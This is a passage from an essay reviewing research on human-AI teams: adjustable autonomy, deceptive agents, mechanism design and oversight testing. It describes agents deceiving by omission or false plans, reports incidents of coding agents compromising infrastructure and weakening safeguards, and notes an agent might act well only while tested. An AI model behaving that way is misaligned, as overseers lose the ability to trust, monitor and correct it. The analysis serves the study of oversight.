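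Mirsky and colleagues argue for continuity with earlier research. They describe a personal assistant that organizes a user's week. It may move a routine appointment by itself but should ask before canceling an important meeting, and it would be of little use if it asked about everything. Researchers have studied such choices for decades as "adjustable autonomy", using models to weigh the quality of a person's decision against the delay and burden of asking for it. Mirsky and colleagues want designers to combine these models with language models and to keep an explicit record of who has promised to do what.

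They accept that the older guarantees hold only under the older assumptions, and may fail when an agent misreads a sentence or a tool does something unexpected. Lou and colleagues want to keep the theory of team awareness and find its limits, so the two papers are closer than their emphasis suggests. The two groups would disagree about a particular case if one expected regular updates to correct a misunderstanding and the other expected them to make it worse. An experiment that followed people and agents through several model updates could test which expectation is right.

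### When a component has a goal of its own

All the agents in *Aligning AI Teams* were cooperative, with no goals that conflicted with the team's. Mirsky and colleagues warn against confusing unreliability with strategic deception. An unreliable agent reports the wrong number of free beds because it misread a chart, while a deceptive one does so because it benefits from the error. A deceptive agent can also mislead people without saying anything false, by leaving out facts that would change their minds.

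The joint view can describe such a system because co-agency doesn't require a shared aim, but its coordination methods could fail if an agent is deceptive. The agent could seem observable while showing people a false plan, and it could ignore their attempts to redirect it. Even the safety lead would be no protection if it were the agent with a conflicting goal, since it has permission to change every file.

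Recent incidents have made this a practical worry. OpenAI reported in September that it had discovered in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behavior. These brief accounts don't establish that the agents had goals of their own, since an agent could do the same while pursuing its assigned task too single-mindedly. Either way, people would have been unwise to rely on the agents' own reports.

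Gutoreva and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from the growing closeness of people and AI. They argue that safety must come from designing a single cognitive system in which people and AI regulate each other, not from constraining the AI from outside. They are right that a rule imposed on the AI may miss how the AI affects its user's judgment. But mutual regulation requires the AI to respond to its partner, and an AI with a conflicting goal may not. OpenAI didn't need the agents' agreement to impose an external constraint when it found the compromised infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service that its training runs used and restored it with more restrictions.

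Other fields have methods for components that don't share a goal. Mirsky and colleagues mention mechanism design, the study of rules under which honesty is in each participant's interest. In an invented example, agents for two hospital wards both want the last intensive care bed, which is worth 80 budget points to ward A and 60 to ward B. If the higher claim wins and the winner pays nothing, both agents should exaggerate. But if the winner pays the amount of the losing claim, ward A can claim 80, win and pay 60. Ward B could win by claiming 90, but it would then pay 80 for a bed worth 60 to it, so it does better by telling the truth.

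This works only if the budgets affect what the agents do and the agents can't tamper with them. It also gives the bed to the ward that would pay most, which may not have the sickest patient. So the hospital would still need limits on what each agent can change, and records that the agents can't edit.

The joint view can help test whether these protections work with the people who have to use them. Testers could instruct one agent to hide a mistake, then measure how often the staff and their monitoring software catch it and how quickly they can stop the agent. The test might show that the software raises the right alarm but nobody has time to read it. It couldn't show that an agent will behave well afterward, because an agent with its own goal might recognize the test and wait until it is over to pursue that goal.
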